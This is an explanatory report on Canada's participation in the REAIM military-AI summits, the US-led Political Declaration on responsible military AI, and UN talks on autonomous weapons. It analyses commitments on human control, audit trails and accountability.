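# Canada at the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration on military AI

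## What are these agreements, and who speaks for Canada on military AI?

Canada has endorsed the main international agreements on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. None of these agreements is legally binding, but because no treaty deals specifically with military AI, they contain most of what Canada has promised other governments on the subject for now. In 2024, Canada also agreed to lead the Declaration's working group on accountability with Portugal.

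### Three sets of talks

Governments discuss military AI mainly at the REAIM summits, in meetings of the states that endorsed the Political Declaration, and in United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The three are easy to confuse because many of the same governments attend them all, and because the United States announced its Declaration at the first REAIM summit.

The Declaration and REAIM differ partly in who takes part. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the UN brings together all countries on all issues, while conferences like REAIM include activists and other non-government groups. Stewart valued the Declaration because it lets governments talk privately with each other about military uses alone.

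REAIM is a series of summits with no underlying treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first, South Korea held the second, and Spain held the third on 4 and 5 February 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups take part, but governments control the outcome. According to Just Security's preview of the Spanish meeting, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the programme set aside part of the second day for ministers to finalise the outcome document, while other participants had their own sessions. That document, *Pathways to Action*, describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative". The summits' subject matter ranges from autonomous weapons to logistics, cyber operations and peacekeeping.

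Each summit has produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse: a Call to Action in 2023, a Blueprint for Action in 2024 and *Pathways to Action* in 2026. The Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsers for the latest text, published as REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 states, including Canada but not the United States or China.

The Political Declaration began as an American text, and the United States convened the meetings about it. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Later that month, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 governments besides the United States, including Canada's. By the first full meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024, the total was 54, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting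 on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Fourteen governments that had not endorsed the text attended as observers. Just Security reported that the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025.

The Declaration is at least as broad in scope as REAIM. Its ten measures apply to "military AI capabilities", and the fullest guide to that phrase is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary is good evidence of what its drafters meant. Steene and Jenks interpret the phrase to cover weapons, intelligence analysis, recruitment, promotion and even payroll. They also state that the Declaration does not add to or change states' obligations under international law.

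The Geneva talks take place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or make it hard to spare civilians. The treaty's main text contains general provisions, and its protocols restrict particular weapons. States join each protocol individually. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Conventional weapons* page, Canada was among the first to sign the convention when it opened for signature in 1981.

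Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the CCW's work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its subject is much narrower than that of REAIM or the Declaration, but its results could carry far more weight. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an "instrument". States left open whether this would be a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, or another political document. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept the draft elements in a "rolling text" and revised it as states commented.

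The CCW moves slowly because it works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a review conference, the periodic meeting that decides the treaty's next steps. They agreed to two more years of talks to work out a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots puts the number in favour of a binding instrument at 130, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) in Newsweek. On either figure, a small number of objectors, including the United States, Russia and Israel, held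 back a large majority.

The UN General Assembly has also taken up both subjects. It does not need consensus, so states that lose patience with the CCW may try to move the treaty question there. The REAIM organisers have sponsored Assembly resolutions on military AI, the second of which set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

### What an endorsement is worth in law

A government that endorses a document publicly states its support for the contents, which creates a political commitment. Other governments, members of parliament and campaigners can press the government to keep that commitment, but they cannot take it to court for breaking it. By contrast, a state that ratifies or accedes to a treaty accepts duties under international law, and if it breaches them, the other parties have a legal claim.

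The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms, shows how a binding treaty differs from these agreements. Canada amended its export law to prepare for joining the treaty in 2019. The foreign minister must now refuse an export permit after finding a substantial risk that the goods would lead to a serious violation of human rights or of the laws of war. The REAIM documents and the Political Declaration create no such legal duty. If Canada endorsed a text about training soldiers to use AI and then trained nobody, it would have broken a promise, and its allies might well say so, but that promise alone would give no one a legal remedy.

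The UN researcher Yasmin Afina said in a report carried by ThePrint that some governments hesitated over the 2026 text, even though it was non-binding, because they were uneasy about backing more concrete policies. Their hesitation suggests that they expected others to remember what they endorsed.

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on how parties may fight an armed conflict, applies to weapons with or without software. In its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, Canada wrote that compliance with IHL "is not optional" and singled out three of its principles. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects from it would be excessive compared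 with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking what a target is and calling off a strike when the facts change.

All three require judgement about a particular situation, which is why much of the debate about military AI is about what people must still do themselves.

### Weapons that choose targets, and software that suggests them

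LAWS are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on an exact definition. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too far. States have also argued over "lethal", since a weapon that wounds people or wrecks buildings can raise the same problems as one that kills.

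One candidate is the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone. Its Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, has advertised it as fully autonomous, according to a policy brief from Canada's Balsillie School that cites former US defence secretary Mark Esper. The drone as advertised would fit the definition, but an advertisement is weak evidence of what it can do in combat.

A decision-support system gives people information or options and leaves the decision to them. For example, a program might go through hours of drone video and mark the vehicles that look like rocket launchers. An officer then reviews the marks and decides whether to order a strike. Because the program doesn't fire weapons itself, it falls outside the GGE's subject, however much it influences the officer's decision. Of the three sets of talks, only REAIM and the Declaration cover this kind of software, and their texts are non-binding.

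In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. People who work with a reliable machine tend to trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. Steene and Jenks describe people with this bias as agreeing with a system's recommendations "reflexively or thoughtlessly". An officer who has a few seconds per target and approves every one is formally making decisions, but perhaps exercising little judgement. The states that endorsed *Pathways to Action* accepted that such systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, but they let the degree of human involvement depend on the circumstances.

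### Who does what in Ottawa

Two departments share the work. Global Affairs Canada (GAC), the foreign ministry, handles arms control and disarmament, including the CCW talks. The Department of National Defence (DND) works with the Canadian Armed Forces, which would buy and operate military AI.

The foreign minister is responsible for GAC, and the minister of national defence for DND. Anita Anand was foreign minister in November 2026, when GAC published its *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026). Prime ministers can also direct policy on military AI through mandate letters, which set out what they expect of each minister. In December 2019, the prime minister used one to instruct François-Philippe Champagne, then foreign minister, to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons.

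The public record is thinner below the ministerial level. The best evidence about working-level officials comes from their meeting with disarmament groups in Ottawa on 28 June 2023. The agenda, Global Affairs Canada's *Civil Society Consultations on Disarmament, Arms Control, and Non-proliferation 2023* (2023), listed LAWS under conventional arms control, alongside landmines, small arms and the arms trade. The Government of Canada's *Civil Society Participants List* (2023) includes a large group of officials from GAC's Non-proliferation, Disarmament and Space division. The division had a deputy director for conventional arms control and space security, whose team most likely handled LAWS.

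Staff from GAC's Weapons Threat Reduction Program also came. The programme mainly supports international organisations and civil society groups in bringing more states into conventional arms treaties and putting the treaties into practice. Canada's disarmament diplomats in Geneva, where the CCW meets, joined by video. They included the deputy permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN negotiating body there.

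DND sent people from two policy directorates, one for defence and national security policy and one for "domains and technology". The second seems likely to handle military AI policy, though neither the agenda nor the list assigns the subject to it. The two documents also don't link any named official to military AI or show who went to a REAIM summit. Canada's formal papers in Geneva don't help identify the officials either. The 2025 working paper, for example, is attributed only as "Submitted by Canada".

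GAC can speak for Canada in Geneva, but the first measure in the Political Declaration is that states should have their military organisations adopt its principles, and in Canada that job falls to DND and the armed forces. The disarmament group Project Ploughshares suspects that the two departments see the issue differently. Its *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* suggested that DND was "perhaps keener to keep its options open" on future technology. This is an outsider's tentative reading, but it is plausible because DND would have to work within any limits GAC agreed to.

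### Canada's main steps, 2019 to 2026

- November 2019: In Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019), a statement in Geneva, it recognised the CCW as the appropriate forum for discussing LAWS.
- 13 December 2019: The government released the mandate letter on a ban, as Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* reported.
- February 2023: Canada endorsed the REAIM Call to Action in The Hague.
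- November 2023: The United States listed Canada among the endorsers of the Political Declaration.
- March 2024: Canada and Portugal took on the Declaration's working group on accountability.
- 2024: In a submission to the UN on LAWS, Canada backed the GGE as the central forum.
- September 2024: Canada endorsed the REAIM Blueprint for Action in Seoul.
- September 2025: Forty-two CCW parties declared themselves ready to negotiate on LAWS; Canada was not among them.
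- 21 November 2025: Canada's CCW working paper called for meaningful human control where IHL requires it.
- February 2026: Canada endorsed *Pathways to Action* in A Coruña.
- 21 November 2026: The CCW's parties, of which Canada is one, extended the LAWS talks to 2028.

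## What did Canada's representatives say and sign at the summits?

Canada endorsed the outcome document of each of the three REAIM summits. What its representatives said there is harder to establish, because the public record seems to identify only one of them, Bill Blair, then minister of national defence, who spoke in Seoul in 2024.

| Summit | Outcome document | Canada's representative | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
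|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Not identified | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Bill Blair | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Not identified | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### The Hague, February 2023

It is unclear whether a minister, an ambassador or only officials represented Canada at the first summit. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) reports that about 2,000 delegates came and quotes the two Dutch ministers who hosted the meeting, but it names nobody from Canada. The Canadian government does not appear to have published a list of its delegates.

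The Call to Action (REAIM 2023) has 25 numbered points. The first 16 set out views that the endorsers share, and the last nine contain the call itself, which is mostly a series of invitations to governments, companies and researchers. Point 6 comes closest to a promise about human control. In it, Canada and the other endorsers undertake to "work to ensure" that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI, but they do not guarantee that result.

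In point 12, the endorsers supported human oversight of military AI but acknowledged "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer might, for example, have only a few seconds to review each target. The endorsers set no minimum time for review and no limit on the number of targets one person may handle.

In point 8, they accepted that a country could fall behind militarily by adopting AI too late, or cause inadvertent harm by adopting it before enough research and testing. A defence ministry could cite that point to argue for adopting AI faster or more slowly. In point 19, they invited states to write national strategies and principles for responsible military AI, which Canada partly did the following year.

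The Call to Action does not contain the word "weapon". It refers to international law and legal obligations in general but does not name IHL. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called the Call to Action "modest" and reported that human rights experts and academics complained it failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

Reuters stories conflict on whether China endorsed the 2023 document. According to the 2023 report, both the United States and China signed it. Lee's Reuters story from the Seoul summit, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, also counts China among the 2023 endorsers. But Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which carries later Reuters reporting, describes the endorsers at both earlier summits as "excluding China".

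The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 entries, including both Canada and China. The 2026 story probably mixes up the first two summits, since it also uses the Seoul document's name for both texts.

### Seoul, September 2024

The Department of National Defence's *Minister Blair to travel to the Republic of Korea and Japan* (2024) lists a REAIM roundtable for Blair in South Korea at 1:15 pm on 10 September. Three hours later, he was also due to speak at a meeting of countries in the United Nations Command, the multinational force that upholds the Korean armistice.

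After the trip, the Department of National Defence's *Minister Blair concludes successful visit to the Republic of Korea and Japan* (2024) reported that he had addressed the summit, endorsed the Blueprint and joined other defence ministers at the roundtable. Neither notice names anyone from GAC, though its officials may well have attended. The minister who spoke for Canada was responsible for the armed forces that would use the technology.

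The full speech is in the Department of National Defence's *Minister of National Defence Remarks* (2024). Blair's main commitment was that people would always be "at the forefront of significant decisions", and that Canada would keep mechanisms to hold them accountable. He did not explain which decisions counted as significant or what the mechanisms were. "At the forefront" could describe an officer who examines every target, or a commander who approves an operation and lets software choose the targets within it. Blair didn't mention autonomous weapons in the speech, so it is hard to tell which he meant.

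Blair also said that Canada would use AI only to improve the work of military personnel, not to replace it. He promised that any new system would comply with applicable law, including IHL and human rights law, which Canada's forces already had to follow. Canada was still working on its detailed rules in September 2024. Blair said it "remains committed to developing a framework" for responsible military AI, which would include reducing unintended bias, such as bias related to gender and race.

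In March 2024, Blair announced the DND and Canadian Armed Forces AI Strategy, which aims to make both organisations "AI-enabled" by 2030. In Seoul he described its goals as strategic advantage on the battlefield, better use of resources, and interoperability, meaning that Canadian systems can work with those of allies. The strategy also calls for training and for partnerships with allies to build a workforce that is ready to use AI.

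To carry it out, the department and the armed forces set up an AI Centre. Blair wanted the Centre to become their hub of AI expertise, including for policy, and to speed up experiments, testing and the delivery of AI to troops. That gives the Centre a part in both writing the rules and getting systems into use quickly. Combining these roles makes practical sense, because people who test a system learn where it fails, but it could also make it awkward for the Centre to recommend delay.

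The strategy fits the invitation in point 19 of the Call to Action, but the summit was probably not the main reason for it. Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military* reported that the strategy warns that allies are adopting AI quickly and that potential adversaries are gaining easier access to it. Both would have been reasons for Canada to hurry even if REAIM had never met.

#### The Blueprint and the nuclear clause

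According to Just Security, the Blueprint for Action has 20 actions in three groups: the effect of AI on international peace and security, the practice of responsible AI, and future governance. It is firmer on responsibility than the 2023 Call to Action, in which governments said they would work to keep people accountable. In the Blueprint, they agreed that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines", as quoted by Global News. They also called for safeguards against malfunctions and biased data, and agreed that people should be able to understand, explain and trust what an AI system produces.

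Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the 2023 summit had been about shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action". Just Security judged that the document gave too little detail on how to carry out its 20 actions.

Canada was one of 61 countries that endorsed the text, out of 96 represented at the summit, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). About 30 declined, including China, India and Israel. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

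The most contentious passage concerned nuclear weapons. Endorsers agreed on the importance of keeping human control and involvement in the "employment" of these weapons, which means deciding to use them and carrying out that decision. One danger is that a government might act on a false warning or a bad recommendation from software before anyone has time to question it.

Just Security identified this clause as the main reason for China's refusal. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gave two other explanations, which are compatible with the first. It reported that some observers suspected China wanted to stay free to compete with the United States in military AI, and it said China also prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it thinks the West dominates.

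*Pathways to Action*, the document from the next summit, has no clause on nuclear weapons, and China still did not endorse it. This gives some reason to doubt that the nuclear clause in the Blueprint was decisive. The evidence is weak, though, because the endorsers of *Pathways* also said they were building on the Blueprint, and China may have been unwilling to approve the earlier text indirectly.

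The clause required little of Canada, which has no nuclear weapons. It mattered more for Canada's three nuclear-armed NATO allies, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, all of which endorsed the Blueprint.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Canada also endorsed *Pathways to Action*, but it is unclear who represented the country in Spain. REAIM's (2026) programme, issued three days before the summit, lists most speakers without an affiliation and identifies none as a Canadian official. The organisers held places in a session on regional consultations for unnamed participants from France, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not from Canada. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' closing release, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), gives a total of more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations but does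 not name Canada's. A government can endorse a text without sending a minister, so the endorsement does not show who attended.

This low profile fits an older complaint in Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, where a Canadian disarmament researcher described eight frustrating years of watching the country's "lack of engagement" on military AI, even though it had academics, human rights researchers and companies willing to help. The researcher may have written this before Blair went to Seoul, and one ministerial speech is at least some engagement. But endorsing a document takes much less effort than helping to draft it or hosting a summit, and Canada has not hosted one.

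#### Fewer signatures, and none from Washington

Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 summit signed its text, or about 41%, compared with 64% in Seoul. Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit* named Canada among the main supporters when the total was still 35, so Canada was in the first group to sign. The Spanish foreign ministry later published a list of 45 governments that had joined.

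Of the 57 governments that endorsed the Call to Action, 24 are missing even from that longer list. They include the United States and China, as well as Canada's NATO allies Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn, who both spoke at the summit, similarly argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. They also noted that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

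On that argument, Canada's signature in A Coruña in 2026 probably counts for more than its signatures in 2023 and 2024, because it was the first time Canada endorsed a REAIM text without the United States, its closest ally. The risk was still modest, as Britain, France, Germany and Japan also signed.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to lead REAIM whether or not the great powers take part. Canada would be an obvious candidate, though they don't mention it. But three weeks after the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

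#### What the Pathways ask for

*Pathways to Action* has 28 points and is the most practical of the three documents. Several of its recommendations concern what armed forces should do before, during and after using an AI system.

Point 16 calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare. Government lawyers and technical experts examine what a weapon does and how forces intend to use it to determine whether international law would prohibit that use. As a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Canada already had to conduct these reviews under Article 36, so point 16 adds little to its obligations for weapons. It is less clear whether a program that only suggests targets counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare, and the REAIM text does not settle that question.

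Point 18 calls for audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, along with ways to report incidents and learn from them. Suppose a program marks a farm truck as a rocket launcher and an officer approves a strike on it. With a good audit trail, investigators could find out which version of the software was running, what the officer saw on the screen and for how long, and whether anyone had reported the same error before. Otherwise, they would have to rely on people's memories and whatever the manufacturer chose to disclose.

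The points on accountability depend on records like these. In point 10, endorsers recognised that states and individuals bear legal and ethical responsibility, "rather than machines and algorithms", and undertook to avoid "accountability gaps". Such a gap can arise when a developer, a commander and an operator each made part of a decision and can plausibly blame the others. Point 19 calls for procedures to prevent this through military doctrine, rules of engagement and system design. Point 20 encourages clear chains of command, and suggests digital forensics and reviews after an operation.

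Some of these points use stronger verbs than others. Governments are to "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but they need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. In point 21 they are also to "encourage" the naming of a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work across government. Even the stronger verbs follow an opening line in which the endorsers only "invite" states, companies and others to act "as applicable", so the wording leaves room for a Canadian official to do very little.

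*Pathways* was also less ambitious than some of its advisers had hoped. After the first summit, the Dutch government set up a Global Commission of experts to work out how states could govern military AI, and the commission reported in September 2025. According to RSIS, *Pathways* reflects the commission's guiding principles but leaves out three of its five core recommendations.

### From the summits to the General Assembly

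After the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239, with support from a large majority of states, including the United States. In doing so, the Assembly put military AI on its agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and civil society in a report.

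In that report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states. In October 2025, South Korea and the Netherlands proposed their second resolution, which became 80/58 and set up only the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

Canada backed both. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), delivered to the First Committee that October, Canada said it was "once again fully supportive" of the Korean and Dutch text. It welcomed the text's confirmation that international law, human rights law and the UN Charter apply to military AI, as well as more discussion, including on how AI could help with disarmament and arms control. It also thanked the two sponsors for keeping the cost down. The statement gave AI one paragraph, in which Canada made no proposal of its own.

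The United States voted against the second resolution. In an explanation quoted by Just Security, the Trump administration warned that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American forces. It also objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation.

That was a severe response to three days of informal talks, but Washington had some reason to worry about where they might lead. Just Security also suggested they could lead to an open-ended working group, a formal UN body that any member state can join. In its 2025 statement, Canada did not take a position on creating one.

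## What did Canada take on by endorsing the US-led Political Declaration?

By endorsing the Political Declaration, Canada promised to follow ten broad measures when it develops or uses military AI, and to release information about how it does so. In March 2024 it also agreed to help work out what the three measures on accountability should mean in practice. The Declaration's meetings stopped in 2025, and Canada's working group does not appear to have published anything.

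### When Canada joined

Few governments endorsed the Declaration when the United States launched it on 16 February 2023. American officials then revised the text to win more support. According to Bruun and colleagues, one of the main changes was to drop a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, because some states thought the passage would legitimise nuclear weapons. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reported that the February version also called on governments to discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI. The final version does not mention exports, so by endorsing it Canada made no specific promise about what Canadian companies sell abroad.

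Canada had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists Canada among 31 countries that had joined the United States by then. Those 31 and the United States are the 32 endorsers that Harris announced. Another copy of the fact sheet, in the American Presidency Project's archive, lists 30 countries and omits Canada. That copy is probably an earlier version, in which case Canada either confirmed at the last moment or was left out by mistake.

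Some accounts date these endorsements almost nine months too early. For instance, the Canadian law professor Leah West writes in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024) that 32 states endorsed the Declaration at the Hague summit. Governments there endorsed the REAIM Call to Action instead.

More countries endorsed the declaration after Canada did, including Ukraine, New Zealand and Israel. In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, said almost 60 nations had endorsed it, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Bruun and colleagues counted 58 at the end of that year.

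### Ten measures and six promises

The final text that the U.S. State Department issued is two pages long. Its ten measures, lettered A to J, set out what states "should" do. The table groups them by purpose, as the endorsers later did when they divided the work.

| Purpose | Measures | What states should do | Working group and leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A | Ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | None |
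| Law and supervision | B, C, D | Take steps such as legal reviews; have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems; minimise unintended bias | Oversight: Austria |
| People and records | E, F, G | Ensure that personnel take appropriate care; make methods and data auditable; train users and those who approve use | Accountability: Canada and Portugal |
| Engineering | H, I, J | Give systems well-defined uses; test them throughout their lives; build in safeguards, such as a way to shut them down | Assurance: United States and Bahrain |

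The drafters left a good deal to each government's judgement. Measure D covers only "unintended" bias because, as Steene and Jenks explain, armed forces may want some kinds of bias. A promotion system might deliberately favour people with language skills. Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", which Steene and Jenks take to mean stricter testing where a failure would do more harm.

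Measure F calls for military AI to be "auditable", but only by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not mean to include anyone outside the defence establishment. A parliamentary committee in Ottawa therefore could not cite the measure to demand the data behind a targeting system.

Six commitments follow the measures and use the firmer verb "will". Endorsers will implement the measures, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other countries. They will also make their endorsement public and "release appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures. Outsiders can check this last commitment more easily than most of the others, although each government decides what information is appropriate.

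The Declaration does not ban any weapons or use the phrase "meaningful human control". The closest wording is in its introduction, which refers to using military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander could satisfy that by authorising an autonomous weapon and letting it select its own targets. This helps explain how Austria, which has sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and Israel, which voted against the 2025 resolution, could both endorse the Declaration.

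#### Appropriate care

The Declaration's main standard for individual conduct is "appropriate care", in measure E. West points out that this is not a legal term in IHL or international criminal law. The same phrase appears in a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, that requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

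The United States had resisted the alternative, calling the effort to define meaningful human control "misplaced" in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks. It argued in part that an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it with terrible judgement. That is true, but it does not show that judgement is enough without control, since even an officer with good judgement can do little about a weapon that no longer responds.

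West interprets "appropriate care" as a duty to make conscious decisions for the particular situation. Commanders and operators would have to consider how the system works, their training on it, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and IHL. This reading is sensible, but the Declaration doesn't define the term, so another endorser could adopt a much weaker reading.

### The group that Canada led

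The endorsers held their first full meeting near Washington in March 2024, and 46 of the 54 governments attended. Much of the agenda drew on the Pentagon's methods, including an online toolkit for checking AI projects against its ethical principles. Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defence, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

The delegates chose five countries to lead three working groups for about a year and gather material for a second conference in 2025. The United States kept the most technical subjects, where Mortelmans thought it had the most to offer. Canada and Portugal took on measures E, F and G, which cover the human and institutional side. West describes their task as leading discussions to turn the three measures into best practices.

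No paper, exercise or meeting record from the accountability group appears to be public. The endorsers held a UN side event in October 2024, subtitled "Delivering Concrete Solutions". Its description on UN Web TV mentions expert exchanges and shared best practices but does not name anything the group produced. The group may have done useful work in private, but people outside the governments involved cannot judge it, and armed forces that did not take part cannot copy it.

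### What the three measures mean for a commander

A made-up case shows what the group had to work with. Suppose software proposes 200 targets and 10 are wrong, perhaps because it has classed delivery vans as military vehicles. An officer has to approve each target before a strike. For simplicity, assume the officers approve all 190 correct targets.

Careful reviewers reject eight of the ten wrong targets, so two of the 192 they approve, or about 1%, are wrong. Reviewers with automation bias reject only two, which leaves eight wrong targets among the 198 they approve, or about 4%. With no review at all, 5% would be wrong, so the biased reviewers have made the list only slightly safer even though a person approved every strike.

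Reviewers could easily fall into this habit. Someone who approves everything will be right 19 times out of 20 and may go for days without hearing of a mistake. The commander may not notice either, because 192 approvals and 198 approvals look much alike in a report. One way to check for it would be to slip known errors into the list during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

Measure G addresses this problem most directly. The commander and reviewers should have enough training to know the system's limits, for instance that about one proposal in 20 is wrong and that most errors involve vans. Steene and Jenks expect this understanding to reduce automation bias. It will probably help less if the reviewers have only a few seconds for each target, and measure G sets no minimum time.

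Under measure F, defence personnel should be able to examine the data and methods behind the software. They might discover that its developers trained it on images of open desert, though a commander is about to use it in a town. The measure covers only how developers build a system, so it does not require a log of what each reviewer saw before approving a strike.

Measure E leaves the commander to decide what to do with this knowledge. Appropriate care might mean giving reviewers more time, or leaving the software off in that town. West says a commander should first find out, among other things, how many people or objects in the area have a doubtful status, how recent the system's data is, and whether the system holds back when a target is ambiguous.

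The Declaration sets no numerical limit on errors. A commander whose staff let eight wrong targets through could still claim to have taken appropriate care, and other officers would have no agreed test for rejecting that claim. Canada's group was well placed to propose such a test.

### Who answers for a mistake?

West's paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is the fullest public account of what the group might have done. West, who served in the Canadian Armed Forces for ten years before becoming a lawyer, wrote it to support Canada's leadership of the group, and DND paid for part of the work.

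West advises the group not to spend time on whether anyone can be held responsible when military AI goes wrong, because existing law already provides for that. The reasoning starts with command responsibility, under which commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. West argues that using AI does not change this duty.

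After an unlawful strike, investigators would therefore ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised a use that suited its design and complied with IHL, and responded properly when something went wrong. If so, the fault may lie with a programmer, manufacturer or operator, and the law can deal with them too.

Human Rights Watch and other critics of autonomous weapons had already disputed this. According to West, they argue that so many people are involved with such a weapon that investigators may be unable to tell who was responsible. Prosecutors may also be unable to prove that anyone intended the crime, knew it would happen or should have known. If the cause is a software error that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no guilty person.

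West largely concedes this last point. West calls an unforeseeable hardware failure a malfunction and an unforeseeable software failure an error. In both cases nobody is at fault, so nobody is criminally liable. For errors, West relies instead on state responsibility. The acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, even if a weapon behaves unpredictably. A state that breaks IHL in this way must stop, guarantee that it will not happen again and make full reparations.

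West's claim that there is no accountability gap therefore depends on treating a government's duty to make amends as accountability. That duty is valuable, but it differs from punishing a person. In West's account, an injured state has to invoke the duty, so a family whose home was hit would need a government to take up its claim. If the family's own government launched the strike, that government would have little reason to do so.

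The best argument for West's position is that the law has never held someone responsible for every civilian death. When a conventional missile veers off course because of a hidden defect, there may be no crime. West argues that the proper test is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable than it is now. The critics have the stronger argument on this narrower question, because West also accepts that software errors are more likely in weapons that use AI. If armed forces use many more of these weapons, there could be more deaths for which no individual is to blame.

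The case of the 200 targets falls mostly outside the dispute. Proper testing would have shown that about one proposal in 20 was wrong, so such mistakes were foreseeable. A commander who knew the error rate and gave reviewers three seconds per target could not plausibly blame the software. Prosecutors might still struggle to prove a war crime, because they would need evidence of what the commander knew or had reason to know. Military discipline for careless conduct may be more realistic.

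#### Predictability, training and discipline

West wanted Canada to concentrate on what a responsible commander needs before relying on AI, which West sums up as predictability, training and discipline. A system that learns from data will never be entirely predictable, but armed forces can limit where it operates, for how long and on what scale. West also draws on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who argues that units should monitor such weapons continuously, be able to override them or shut them down, and review their performance after each operation.

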